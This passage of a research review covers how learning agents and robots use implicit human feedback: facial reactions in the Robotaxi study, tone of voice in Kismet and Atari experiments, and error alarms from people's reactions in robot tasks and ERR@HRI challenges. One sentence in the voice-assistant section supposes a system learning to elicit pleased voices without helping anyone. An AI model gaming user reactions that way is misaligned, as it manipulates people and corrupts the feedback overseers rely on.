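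Cui and colleagues used recorded reactions from all the observers to test how well the update recovers from a bad starting point. They tried six sets of starting probabilities, and in four of them the agent found the true order after enough events. The hardest case gave 90% probability to an order that ranked passengers correctly but swapped the two penalties, which fits with the similarity between reactions to roadblocks and parked cars.

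### Results

The researchers trained the mapping on two of each observer's three sessions and tested it on the third. In the test, it ranked the three rewards better than guessing (p = 0.0024). It still did so when trained without the hand-marked gestures, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0207). The training and test sessions came from the same 17 people, so this test doesn't show that the mapping works on new observers.

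In a live test with ten new observers, the taxi updated its probabilities from each observer's face during a single session and changed its driving accordingly. It scored better than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the order it rated most probable was one that leads to good driving. If that means any order with passengers on top, a guess would be right one time in three, and seven or more right out of ten would happen by luck about 2% of the time. But the taxi became confident in such an order in only three sessions.

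The pandemic forced the researchers to run this test informally, with friends in their own homes. The observers weren't paid and didn't drive the taxi first, so they had less reason to care about the score and understood the game less well. The researchers suspect that both changes made the results worse. But friends may also have been more attentive or expressive than strangers. The researchers' summaries differ slightly. The appendix counts nine sessions with a positive score, eight of which were significantly better than random driving.

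For the third test, the researchers applied the mapping to a robot arm that put cans in a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original observers each watched seven short recorded movements from a set of eight, earning $2 for each correct item and losing $1 for each wrong one. The researchers reduced the mapping's output to a single score for how positive a reaction looked, averaged it over each movement and all the observers, and ranked the eight movements by the result. The rank correlation with the true outcomes was 0.70 (p = 0.034).

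This is the most striking number in the study, but it comes from eight movements and pools the reactions of everyone who watched. A household robot would usually have one person's reactions to one attempt. The average scores were also close together, ranging from 0.045 to 0.163. The mapping had been trained on the same observers' faces, so the test shows transfer to a new task but not to new people and a new task at once. The arm followed fixed movements, so the test did not involve learning a policy.

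All three tests compare the system with guessing or random driving, and none compares it with feedback from a button. An observer could give the agent the whole order in three button presses by rating one object of each kind, whereas in most of the live sessions the taxi was still uncertain after watching someone's face for the full session. The agent also has much more information in Robotaxi than it would in an ordinary task, because the three values are known, each object always has the same value, and a collision marks the moment of each event. Its actions have little effect on rewards much later, so the test doesn't show whether facial reactions can help an agent learn to plan.

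### What has followed

Few systems since 2020 have trained an agent from facial reactions, and nobody appears to have repeated the Robotaxi experiment in print with a larger group of observers. The 2024 survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* still illustrates facial feedback with the work of Li, Arakawa, Veeriah and their colleagues. In 2018, Natasha Jaques and colleagues used faces to improve a sketching model, but that model generated drawings and was not an agent that acts step by step.

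More recent work has focused on datasets and error detection. *REACT* (2024) provides two datasets of people's reactions to robots and their deliberate ratings over time. Its early findings suggest that software needs the history of an interaction to interpret a reaction. The EMPATHIC mapping uses only a few seconds around each event, so it lacks this history. *Why the face?* (2025) used a wearable sensor to detect robot errors from bystanders' faces, and its models worked best when trained for a single person.

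Researchers who train policies on implicit feedback have often used brain signals. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) trained agents with feedback from decoders built on 12 people's brain recordings. For nearly all 12, the agent learned faster than one that received only rare rewards from the task, even when the decoder was only moderately accurate. This supports the idea that a noisy signal can still help if its errors are mostly random. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* used similar signals to train a simulated arm to move objects around obstacles, and the arm performed about as well as one trained with detailed rewards from the task.

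Those results depend partly on the comparison, since a signal can add the most when the task gives little feedback of its own. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) used recordings of blood flow in the brains of 21 people who watched or steered a robot. Adding the brain signal to the agent's reward gave little or no improvement. The signal helped more when the researchers used it to adjust the agent's estimates of how good each action was. The usefulness of facial reactions may depend just as much on where they enter the learning process, but the face experiments have not compared the options.

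## What does tone of voice tell a learning agent?

When people speak to an agent, their words may already show whether they approve. Tone can also show how strongly they feel, or whether they mean what they say. For example, a transcript of "okay" is the same whether the speaker is pleased or doubtful.

### Measuring one word

Software usually measures a voice's pitch, energy, speaking rate and pauses. Speaking rate is the number of syllables per second or, for a single word, how long the word lasts. How the pitch changes over time also matters, since a rise at the end of a word can turn a statement into a question.

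These numbers mean little until the software compares them with the speaker's usual voice. The standard method is a z-score, which subtracts the speaker's average and divides by their standard deviation (how much their voice typically varies). Here is the same woman saying "okay" twice, with invented numbers and z-scores in brackets:

| Feature | Her average and standard deviation | "Okay" in approval | "Okay" in doubt |
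|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | 200 Hz, 20 | 230 Hz (+1.5) | 190 Hz (−0.5) |
| Pitch change at the end | −10 Hz, 15 | −25 Hz (−1.0) | +20 Hz (+2.0) |
| Loudness | 62 dB, 4 | 66 dB (+1.0) | 58 dB (−1.0) |
| Length of the word | 0.40 s, 0.08 | 0.32 s (−1.0) | 0.60 s (+2.5) |
| Pause before it | 0.3 s, 0.2 | 0.2 s (−0.5) | 0.9 s (+3.0) |

Suppose a man whose pitch averages 120 Hz, with a standard deviation of 15 Hz, says "okay" at 140 Hz. His z-score is +1.3, close to the woman's when she approves, although his voice is 50 Hz lower than hers when she doubts. A system that links high pitch with approval, without adjusting for each speaker's usual pitch, would rate nearly everything she says as more approving than nearly everything he says.

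The choice of baseline also matters, because almost any word spoken as if to a small child may look emphatic compared with the calm reading that Knierim and colleagues used.

Different emotions also have similar effects on the voice, and a z-score can't correct for this. Fear, anger and joy all arouse the body and make speech faster, louder and higher-pitched (Breazeal and Aryananda, 2002, *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*). Loudness and pitch are therefore more reliable signs of how worked up people are than of whether they are pleased.

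### Early robots that responded to tone

Breazeal and Aryananda worked around this problem by using how pitch rises and falls. They drew on the psychologist Anne Fernald's finding that mothers use distinct pitch patterns with babies. Praise rises and then falls in an exaggerated curve, while prohibitions are low, loud and clipped. Calls for attention tend to rise, and comforting speech tends to fall smoothly.

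Kismet was an expressive robot head whose infant-like face encouraged people to talk to it like a baby. Researchers trained its software on 726 recordings of two women who often interacted with it. The software first used energy to separate quiet speech from loud speech. It then used pitch and energy to pick out prohibitions, and looked for the rise and fall that distinguishes praise from a call for attention. On 371 new recordings of the same women, it chose correctly among five categories, including neutral speech, 82% of the time.

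The team then tested Kismet with five other women, speaking English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian. An observer rated how strongly each utterance conveyed its message. The software recognised 20 of 23 strong prohibitions, but only 12 of 36 medium ones, 6 of 20 weak ones and one of 14 weak utterances of praise. It never confused praise with prohibition, and it usually classed the mild utterances it missed as neutral. A learner would miss much of the feedback rather than learn the opposite lesson. But people who aren't trying to teach probably sound mildly annoyed more often than they scold, so their tone would be the hardest to use.

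Praise and prohibition changed the robot Kismet's simulated emotional state, which it displayed by smiling or hanging its head, but Kismet didn't learn a task from them. In *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, Kim and Scassellati used tone as a reward. Their humanoid robot, Nico, could already wave, and it adjusted its wave according to a person's tone. Knierim and colleagues report that the system measured energy and two kinds of variation in the sound over 25-millisecond snippets. It then used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, to find the wave the tutor liked best.

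Tone doesn't always work as a reward, however. Tsui, Scassellati and colleagues (2009), in *How people talk when teaching a robot*, observed people talking to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. Participants used intensely emotional tones without prompting, and they also spoke before the dinosaur had finished acting. The paper therefore distinguishes three kinds of speech: direction, given before an action; guidance, given as the robot shows what it intends to do; and feedback, given afterwards. An encouraging "yes!" while the robot is still reaching may mean "keep going", but a standard reinforcement learning agent would credit it to whatever it did last. Such agents also assume that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward, whereas participants spoke differently depending on how well the dinosaur had done so far.

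### How teachers said "yes" and "no"

Knierim and colleagues tested whether tone tracks an agent's performance. In their first study, 14 pairs of participants played a version of the Robotaxi game, in which a robot had to carry a nut to a squirrel without hitting any of three bombs. One participant, the teacher, saw the whole map and could only say "yes" or "no". The other heard the teacher and secretly steered the robot, but saw only an empty grid. The researchers used a hidden person because teachers seemed to put less expression into their voices in pilot tests where the robot followed a fixed route. This suggests that people may stop using their tone if it has no effect.

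Teachers said "yes" more often than "no", but they said "no" more emphatically. Loudness and energy differed significantly between the two words for 13 of the 14 teachers, and "no" was louder. Pitch differed for seven.

Part of this difference may come from the words themselves. "No" is voiced throughout, while "yes" ends in a hiss that lowers its average energy, so "no" might measure louder even when the speaker feels neutral about the robot. The baseline paragraph that teachers read contained neither word, so it can't correct for this.

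The researchers also compared tone with advantage, meaning how close each move was to the best one available. Loudness and energy correlated significantly with advantage for three of the 14 teachers. The correlation was 0.25 at most, and for one teacher it was −0.25, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Pitch did so for one teacher. The length and repetition of the words showed no link with advantage, and no correlation held across the whole group.

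Even these weak correlations overstate what tone contributes, because the researchers had given every "no" a negative value, so every "yes" ranked above every "no". A teacher who said "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones in a flat voice would still have produced a positive correlation.

Their second study avoids this problem. One person played three Atari games for ten minutes each and said "yes" or "no" while playing. The researchers compared tone with the game's rewards separately for each word. Loudness and energy showed no consistent pattern, but a higher-pitched "yes" tended to go with larger rewards, and a higher-pitched "no" with smaller ones.

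This is better evidence that tone shows how good or bad an event is, but it comes from a single speaker, and pitch was one of several features the researchers tried. In the first study, pitch tracked advantage for fewer teachers than loudness and energy did, so a designer can't assume that the same measurement will work for every person or task.

### Does tone speed up learning?

To test whether tone helps an agent learn, the researchers first added it to TAMER, a method in which an agent learns to predict a person's feedback. They used recordings from the four sessions with no gaps in their data. One version learned only from the words, while the other also used the average of the speaker's normalised pitch, loudness and energy. Both versions spread the credit for each word over the last three moves to allow for delayed reactions.

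The version with tone chose the best move significantly more often for three of the four teachers. The average across all four was also higher, but not significantly. The test used recorded moves, so neither version could act on its own choices and get feedback on them.

Combining words and tone in one number can also turn a quiet "no" into praise, because the z-score of a quiet word is negative and multiplying it by −1 for "no" makes it positive. A designer can avoid this by letting tone change only the size of the feedback, not its sign. The paper doesn't explain how its agent handled quiet words.

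For the Atari games, the researchers used T-REX, which learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. They added a loss, called the contrastive audio loss, that compares snippets of play during which the demonstrator said the same word. For two snippets with predicted total rewards R₁ and R₂, it uses

similarity = 1 / (1 + |R₁ − R₂|),

divided by a number called the temperature, which grows with the difference in pitch. Training raises this quantity for pairs with the same word, relative to pairs with different words. If the predicted rewards are 10 and 11, the similarity is 0.5, and making them equal raises it to 1. With a temperature of 0.5, that change lowers the loss by 1.0. With a temperature of 1, it lowers the loss by only 0.5. The network therefore has more reason to give two "yes" snippets the same reward if the person said both at a similar pitch.

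| Game | Pitch and reward, "yes" | Pitch and reward, "no" | T-REX score | With the audio loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.13 | −0.12 | 414 | 663 | 60% |
| Seaquest | 0.20 | −0.77 | 679 | 704 | 4% |
| Space Invaders | 0.37 | −0.38 | 1,235 | 1,781 | 44% |

It's unclear how much of these gains came from tone. The researchers didn't test a version that used only the words, and in these games "yes" and "no" already separated good moments from bad ones. The pattern across games also suggests that pitch wasn't the main cause. Ms. Pac-Man had the largest gain, although its correlations between pitch and reward were small and not significant. Seaquest had the strongest correlation but almost no gain. The scores are the best of three training runs, so they don't show how much the results varied.

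### Voice assistants

Spoken dialogue systems seem an obvious place to use tone because they already record the user's voice. For example, a caller might sound frustrated, hear a calm reply and then sound relieved. A system might detect the frustration in the caller's voice, deliver the reply in a calm tone, or learn from the caller's tone by treating the relief as a reward for the reply. Developers often describe all three abilities as empathy or emotional intelligence, but only the third uses a nonverbal reaction as feedback.

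The Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), from the voice software company Hume AI, can detect tone of voice. In a test reported by Hume's founder, Alan Cowen, in *Introducing EVI 3*, participants asked the same question while acting one of nine emotions, then rated how well the system recognised the emotion. The 2025 version of EVI scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on eight of the nine. Hume ran the test itself, and acted emotions are probably easier to recognise than spontaneous ones.

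Much recent research concerns speaking with tone. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) trains a model on several spoken versions of the same reply, which differ only in delivery. A separate network measures how closely the emotion in each version matches that in a human recording, and the model learns to prefer the closest version over the furthest.

Other researchers train a reward model to score each reply. *WavReward* (2025) gives its highest score only if both the content and the tone are right, so a history lesson in an angry voice scores lower if the user asked for a happy one. The reward model in *EchoChat* (2026) also receives the user's speech. It scores the reply's content from 0 to 5 and gives a 0 or 1 for whether its tone suits the user's emotional state. *SDiaReward* (2026) scores a reply in the context of the whole conversation before it. All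 three use the user's earlier speech to help judge which reply would be suitable, but none uses how the user sounds after hearing the reply.

Hume AI's *Introducing Hume’s Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) API* describes EVI as "trained on human reactions to optimize for positive expressions". Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* claims that EVI improves itself by learning from users' reactions, but gives no method or results. According to Marketplace (2024), the training data were podcasts, other media and recordings of Hume's psychology experiments, so the reactions may have come from research participants rather than customers.

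A later article, Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt*, describes a different signal, which comes from a reward model trained on recordings that human raters have labelled. These labels are explicit feedback from other people. Outsiders can examine EVI only until 13 November 2026, when access will end, according to Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* page. Google DeepMind agreed in January to license Hume's technology and hire Cowen, according to PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, which cites Wired.

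The closest published method uses text and a simulated user. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), a language model writes several replies at one point in a conversation, and a program playing the user responds to each and reports an emotion score. Each reply's reward is its score minus the average for all the replies, which the paper calls the emotion advantage. Suppose a passenger is angry about a cancelled train, and three replies leave the simulated passenger at −0.8, −0.5 and −0.2. The rewards are −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Without subtracting the average, all three rewards would be negative, even though the model didn't cause the cancellation.

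It would be hard to do the same with real voices, because a real caller hears only one reply and the system can't observe how they would have reacted to the others. One reaction would also have to train a very large number of choices. *WavAlign* (2026) describes this difficulty for ordinary preference ratings, which give a single judgment on speech made up of many small pieces of sound. It uses preferences to adjust only the content and trains the sound separately. A sigh at the end of a call is also a single judgment, and the system would first have to establish that the sigh was about the reply. Such a system could also learn to elicit pleased voices without helping anyone. Software that infers emotions from voices may also fall under EU rules on emotion recognition.

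### Sarcasm, politeness and dialect

Sarcasm would cause the worst errors in a system that uses words to judge whether feedback is positive or negative and tone to judge how strong it is. Such a system would treat a loud, drawn-out "oh, yes, wonderful" after a robot drops a cup as strong praise. Cowen's tests included sarcasm among the 30 styles that the model had to perform, but not among the nine emotions that it had to recognise. In principle, software can detect sarcasm from a mismatch between the words, the tone and what has just happened. But to detect the mismatch, the robot would already have to know that the cup broke, so it would learn little from the remark.

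Politeness weakens negative feedback. Knierim's teachers said "yes" more than "no", which fits this, although they may have seen more good moves than bad. Kismet is a clearer example. When it looked sad after a scolding, several of the women felt guilty, and one apologised to it: "Sorry, are you okay now?" An agent that looks hurt by criticism may therefore receive less of it. Comparing each remark with the person's own average can correct for someone who always sounds pleasant, but not for someone who becomes more polite as they get more annoyed.

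The meaning of pitch also depends on language and dialect. Kismet's results in five languages suggest that strong praise and prohibition sound similar across them, but the speakers were five women using exaggerated, baby-directed speech. Breazeal and Aryananda note that even people find it hard to recognise intent from the tone of ordinary speech between adults. In Mandarin, pitch also distinguishes one word from another. Some speakers of Australian English end plain statements with a rise, and software that links a final rise with doubt would misclassify those statements as unsure. Subtracting a speaker's average pitch doesn't remove the rise, so the software would also need data on how often and how far that speaker's voice normally rises, as in the second row of the "okay" example.

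## Can people's reactions tell a robot that it has made a mistake?

A reaction that is too ambiguous to use as a reward may still work as an alarm, because an alarm only has to make the robot stop and ask. Even a sarcastic "wonderful" after a robot drops a cup can set off the alarm if the software detects the reaction.

Misreadings also do less damage when a robot treats reactions as alarms rather than rewards. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup correctly when the person winces at a phone call. An agent that learns from rewards may treat the wince as a penalty and become less likely to carry cups that way. A robot that treats the wince as an alarm stops and asks whether everything is all right, and loses only a few seconds if the person says yes. The answer is explicit feedback, so the robot only needs the wince to decide when to ask.

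### What people do when a robot fails

*Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) analysed 201 videos from five experiments. It divided errors into technical failures and social norm violations, in which the robot departs from how people expect an exchange to go, for example by not answering. People moved their heads a lot but made few gestures. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report that summarises the team's later work, counts 578 error situations in the videos. People often smiled during these situations, and some stopped moving when the error began.

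In another experiment by the team, participants liked a deliberately faulty robot better than one that made no mistakes. Some of the smiles may therefore have been genuine.

Whether people smile at a failure also depends on the task. Kontogiorgos, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Cross-Corpus Analysis of Human Reactions to Robot Conversational Failures*, compared two sets of recordings in which a hidden operator made a robot fail on purpose. In one, 44 people cooked spring rolls while a robot or a smart speaker gave them instructions. In the other, people discussed with a robot how to rank a list of items, such as equipment for surviving in a desert. The failures included wrong answers, missing or late replies, and repetition. The researchers measured people's faces and voices while they were speaking:

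| Average during people's replies | Cooking, no failure | Cooking, failure | Ranking, no failure | Ranking, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of smile (lip corners pulled up) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Loudness | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Number of words | 4.4 | 7.3 | 14.1 | 7.6 |

People spoke louder after failures in both tasks, but they smiled more after failures in the cooking task and less after failures in the ranking task. Their replies also got longer after failures in the cooking task, because a confused cook has to ask for clarification, while one who gets a clear instruction can pick up the cucumber without saying much. In the ranking task, people talked at length when the discussion went well and said less when it broke down.

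The researchers also concluded that people looked at the robot after failures in both tasks. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes largely from head direction, which on average shifted toward the robot vertically but slightly away from it horizontally.

### Detecting a failure in conversation

Kontogiorgos and colleagues then trained software to distinguish replies after a failure from other replies, and tested it on people whose recordings it had not trained on. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

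| Signals | Cooking | Ranking | Trained on cooking, tested on ranking | Trained on ranking, tested on cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and head | 64.3% | 62.8% | 49.9% | 40.7% |
| Voice | 68.4% | 70.8% | 52.6% | 46.5% |
| Words | 69.3% | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| All three | 75.1% | 77.4% | 55.7% | 49.6% |

The face was less useful than voice or words. Adding it to the other two raised accuracy by only 1.7 points in the cooking task and 0.4 points in the ranking task. However, the measurements cover only the time when people were speaking, so they leave out facial expressions people made while silent.

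None of the detectors worked well on the task it wasn't trained on. The face detector trained on the ranking task did worse than guessing on the cooking task, probably in part because it had learned that smiles go with success. An alarm that learns to look for displeasure still depends on what a reaction means. One that responds to any strong change in the face avoids this problem, but it will also respond to delight.

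### Detecting a dropped box from the face

People may say nothing during a physical task, so the robot has to rely more on their faces. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) asked 23 people to teach a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta by guiding it by hand. The robot unpacked one box correctly and dropped the other. The teaching had no effect, because the researchers had programmed every movement in advance.

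All 23 people noticed the drop, but two showed no visible reaction, and two others kept reacting to ordinary movements of the robot. The researchers trained their detector on the remaining 19. It works in three steps:

1. Three times a second, software estimates the strength of 17 facial action units.
2. A small neural network classifies each moment as "error" or "no error" and gives its confidence, from 0 to 1.
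3. The system adds up the confidence of all the "error" moments among the last 11, which cover 3.67 seconds. If the total reaches 6, it raises an alarm.

If the network is 90% confident each time, six "error" moments add up to 5.4 and a seventh brings the total to 6.3, so a twitch lasting a third of a second can't set off the alarm. But the alarm also requires at least two seconds of reaction, which accounts for much of the delay. People reacted an average of half a second after the drop, and the alarm typically came 3.25 seconds after it. When the researchers tested the method on each of the 19 people after training it on the other 18, it missed no drops and raised 0.61 false alarms per person.

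The detector did worse on a new task, in which five other people each watched the robot make three errors while sorting pipes and joints into bins. The detector missed 4 of the 15 errors, and its typical delay rose to 5.98 seconds. The delay was longest, at 8.48 seconds, when the robot failed to pick something up. Retraining the detector on one round from each person cut the delay in the other rounds by 0.74 seconds.

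All the false alarms came from reactions to something else the robot had done, such as relief when it placed an object correctly. The detector also failed on the four people whom the researchers had left out of training, missing the drop for the two who didn't react and raising two false alarms for each of the two who reacted to everything. The first experiment's result of no misses therefore applies only to people whose faces reacted to the error and otherwise stayed fairly calm.

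### A robot that pauses and asks

A robot can reduce the harm from false alarms by checking with the person. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built this check into a robot arm that worked alongside people. They describe it as the first system to use such reactions to detect errors during a live task. It works as follows:

1. Two cameras film the person's face while a microphone records their speech.
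2. A model estimates at each moment whether the facial action units look like a reaction to an error. If it flags more than half of a four-second window, the system registers a possible error.
3. A language model sorts what the person says into commands, error reports, answers, reactions and irrelevant remarks. A spoken reaction also counts as a possible error.
4. The system checks whether the robot is moving or has moved in the last three seconds. If not, it ignores the reaction.
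5. If the robot has moved, it pauses and asks a yes-or-no question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" The researchers made sure that the question never mentions an error, so as not to suggest that the robot often makes them.
6. If the person confirms a problem, the robot apologises and carries out a recovery that the researchers programmed in advance. If the person says all is well, the system temporarily requires a stronger facial reaction before it asks again.

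The movement check is a simple way to link a reaction to the robot. It would filter out a wince at a phone call if the arm is still, but not if the arm is moving. The robot pauses in response to a reaction alone, but changes its behaviour further only after the person has answered.

The researchers compared this system with one that relied only on people reporting errors aloud. Two groups of 14 people each used a different system, first to build a small bench and then to pack boxes. In the assembly task, the robot failed to grasp a pipe and also picked up the wrong one. In the packing task, it put a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies and stopped for seven seconds while holding some earbuds.

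| | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, reports only | 11.22 s | 6.74 s |
| Average delay, reactions and reports | 8.98 s | 4.78 s |
| – errors the robot detected from reactions | 7.70 s | 5.44 s |
| – errors people reported | 9.77 s | 4.04 s |
| Share of errors the robot detected from reactions | 38.5% | 53.8% |
| Errors detected, reports only | 100% | 91.7% |
| Errors detected, reactions and reports | 100% | 100% |

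In assembly, both systems caught every error, but the one that used reactions detected them about two seconds sooner. People still reported most of the errors themselves. Facial reactions triggered 60% of the detections from reactions and speech triggered the rest, so the system caught about 23% of all assembly errors from the face. In packing, it caught about 46% this way, although the researchers had trained the face model only on an assembly task.

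The time gain comes only partly from faces being quicker than words. In packing, the delay was shorter for errors that people reported than for errors the robot detected from reactions, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. People with the new system also reported errors sooner than the other group, by 1.45 seconds in assembly and 2.70 seconds in packing. The researchers suggest that the robot's questions encouraged prompt reports. The robot may also have noticed some errors before slower people had spoken, so that mostly fast reports were counted. The assembly difference is also uncertain, since the published test result gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, not the reported 0.038.

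For errors the robot detected from reactions, the researchers stopped timing when the system flagged the reaction, before the robot asked its question. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop the robot before it does more harm, but the robot can't correct anything until the person answers.

People who used the new system were more satisfied with how the robot handled errors, with a median of 6.25 out of 7 compared with 5. One participant doubted that the robot could fix an error and hadn't planned to report it, but did when asked. Another felt uncomfortable criticising the robot and was relieved when it noticed the mistake itself. Participants reportedly didn't mind needless questions, but the researchers don't report how many the robot asked. Each person used the system for one session of about 50 minutes, and a worker who hears the same question every day may be less patient.

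### Faces the software has not seen before

A robot in a public place meets strangers, so its detector has to work on new faces. Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023), in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, filmed people through their webcams as they watched videos of robots and humans failing. Their network, BADNet, reached a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of up to 95%. But 40 of the 46 videos show a failure, so a program that raised an alarm every time would have a precision of about 87%.

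The latest ERR@HRI challenge, a competition to detect robot errors from people's behaviour, used these recordings for a harder test. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) trained a network of the same kind on 36 people and tested it on 9 others. The network's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 0.89 for failures but only 0.11 for harmless videos. The average of the two, called macro F1, was 0.502. A program that always raised an alarm would have had a macro F1 of about 0.46, so the network had learned very little.

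The organisers also set a task that could help a robot stop before it makes a mistake. In the recordings, 29 people watched videos that cut off before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. The software had to infer each prediction from about two seconds of the person's face. The organisers' network scored 0.564, where 0.5 is chance. The labels are people's predictions, not the actual outcomes, so even software with a perfect score would only detect what people expected.

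Three teams submitted valid entries, and each beat the organisers' network on at least one task. The organisers don't give the teams' scores.

The previous edition, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), tested error detection on nearly 16 hours of recordings of 42 people talking to a social robot or a voice assistant. Human annotators marked 414 errors, such as interrupting the user or failing to respond, and noted that users didn't react to all of them. The organisers' model used people's faces, head movements, voices and words. On five new people, it detected 39.5% of the errors and raised 163 false alarms. Combining these figures with the published F1 score of 0.24 gives about 34 of 86 errors caught, with nearly five false alarms for each. A robot that stopped to ask after every alarm would keep interrupting the conversation. Two teams beat this model, but the organisers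 don't report by how much.

*Why the face?* uses a neckband camera because a fixed camera loses sight of people when they move. The band has two infrared cameras that point up at the chin and cheeks. Each wearer first spends about five minutes copying facial movements in front of a phone, so that a network can learn to reconstruct 52 facial movements and the angle of the head from the neckband's view. In the study, each wearer then watched 30 videos, 20 with failures and 10 without. *Why the face?* analysed data from 25 of the 30 people recruited, and excluded the others for reasons such as large earrings that disturbed the image.

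| Test | Neck camera | Ordinary camera |
|---|---|---|
| People the detector had not seen | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| Same person, after training on 5% of their data | 84.7% | 78.8% |

About 58% of the frames came from harmless videos, so always answering "no error" would be right about 58% of the time. On new people, the neck camera was only about eight percentage points more accurate than that.

The results for a single person are much better, but probably too optimistic. The researchers chose the 5% at random from all of a person's recordings, so the detector could be trained and tested on different moments of the same reaction. It may have partly learned what the person's face looked like during a particular video. Testing on videos not used in training would show whether it can recognise the same person's reaction to a new mistake.

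### A coffee robot in a university hallway

All of these experiments kept people in front of the robot or a screen. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues placed a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day. Customers ordered on a touch screen and watched the robot load a capsule, place a cup and press the button. Some of the robot's mistakes were planned, such as leaving out the capsule, and others were not. Researchers were present only to restock the machine.

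The team marked the recording zone with tape on the floor. Signs beside it and on the doors to the hallway explained that cameras would record anyone who stepped into the zone. Customers gave explicit consent on the touch screen before ordering, and the team kept recordings only of people who had completed a written consent form. The camera that detected when someone approached didn't store its video, and the team excluded the speech of passers-by.

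The data cover 39 visits by 49 people, who experienced 43 errors and reacted to 42 of them (97.67%). Human annotators found these reactions on video without an automatic detector, so the result doesn't show that software can detect them.

| Reaction | After errors (share of 43 errors) | At other times (share of 39 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
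| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Shaking the head | 9% | 3% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The first column shows the percentage of errors that led to a smile. The second shows the percentage of visits that included at least one smile unrelated to an error. Visits lasted 5.4 minutes on average, so the similar percentages for smiling don't mean that a smile is as likely at any other moment as it is after an error. If smiles came at random during visits, often enough for 62% of visits to include at least one, only about 3% of ten-second periods would contain the start of a smile. A smile may therefore contain some information about errors, but a robot that stopped to ask whenever someone smiled would ask needlessly at least once in most visits.

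Grimaces have the opposite weakness. An alarm based on them would have raised no false alarms in these recordings but missed about four errors in five. The annotators could see what the robot was doing, which may have made them more likely to call an expression a grimace after an error.

Body movement shows a similar split. People often leaned in after errors, but they also leaned in to watch the robot work normally. They froze only after errors, and after only 14% of them. This fits the earlier observation that people sometimes stop moving when an error begins. The most useful body signal was physical help, such as handing the robot a cup. The robot already paused when a camera detected a hand in its working area, so it could have treated a reaching hand as a reason to ask what was wrong. But it didn't recognise the help, and some attempts to help caused new errors.

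### Late reactions, groups and repeat visits

People in the hallway took 18.8 seconds on average to react after an error became visible, compared with half a second in the pasta-box experiment. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average a lot. Such delays are less of a problem when reactions are used as an alarm than when a robot learns rewards from them, because the person can explain what went wrong. By then, though, the coffee machine may already have brewed a cup of hot water.

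People often kept reacting to errors that the robot didn't correct, which gave it more chances to detect them. Of 22 such errors, 14 drew further reactions as the consequences unfolded, usually more explicit ones. When the robot dropped a capsule, one customer said "Oh no", and later explained that the machine wouldn't brew without it. In 9 of the 13 visits with more than one error, people stepped in to help, and in 6 they disengaged, for example by looking at their phones or walking away.

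Groups reacted more than people on their own, and they gave extra information about 22 of the 23 errors they experienced, compared with 3 of 20 for people alone. But groups also said about 4.2 sentences per minute that had nothing to do with the robot, compared with 0.1 for people alone. Stiber, Khan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reactions that several members of a group share.

Phones interfered in other ways. People filmed the robot in 44% of visits and used their phones for something else in 38%. A phone can hide a person's face from the camera, and someone reading a message may smile at the message or miss the robot's error.

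Of the seven people who came back, five stopped filming the robot and three paid less attention to it. Three reacted when an error they remembered didn't happen again, with remarks such as "oh it worked this time" or a thumbs up. A detector that looks for any strong reaction would treat these reactions as signs of an error, as the pasta-box detector did with relief. To avoid this, the robot would have to recognise the customer and remember what had gone wrong for them before.

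Some customers also mistook the robot's intended behavior for errors. The robot gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them, and used two at a time so that the coffee wouldn't be too hot to hold. An alarm would have stopped the robot needlessly, but the customers' answers could have shown the designers that the robot needed to explain what it was doing.

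## Can eye movements and facial reactions train language and image models?

Anyone would call a dropped box a mistake, but two chatbot answers can both be acceptable even when one is better. Developers commonly use a reward model to teach a language model which answers are better. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model, a neural network, learns to score the chosen answer higher. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

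For each pair, training lowers the loss −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer, and σ turns their difference into a probability. Equal scores give the chosen answer a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

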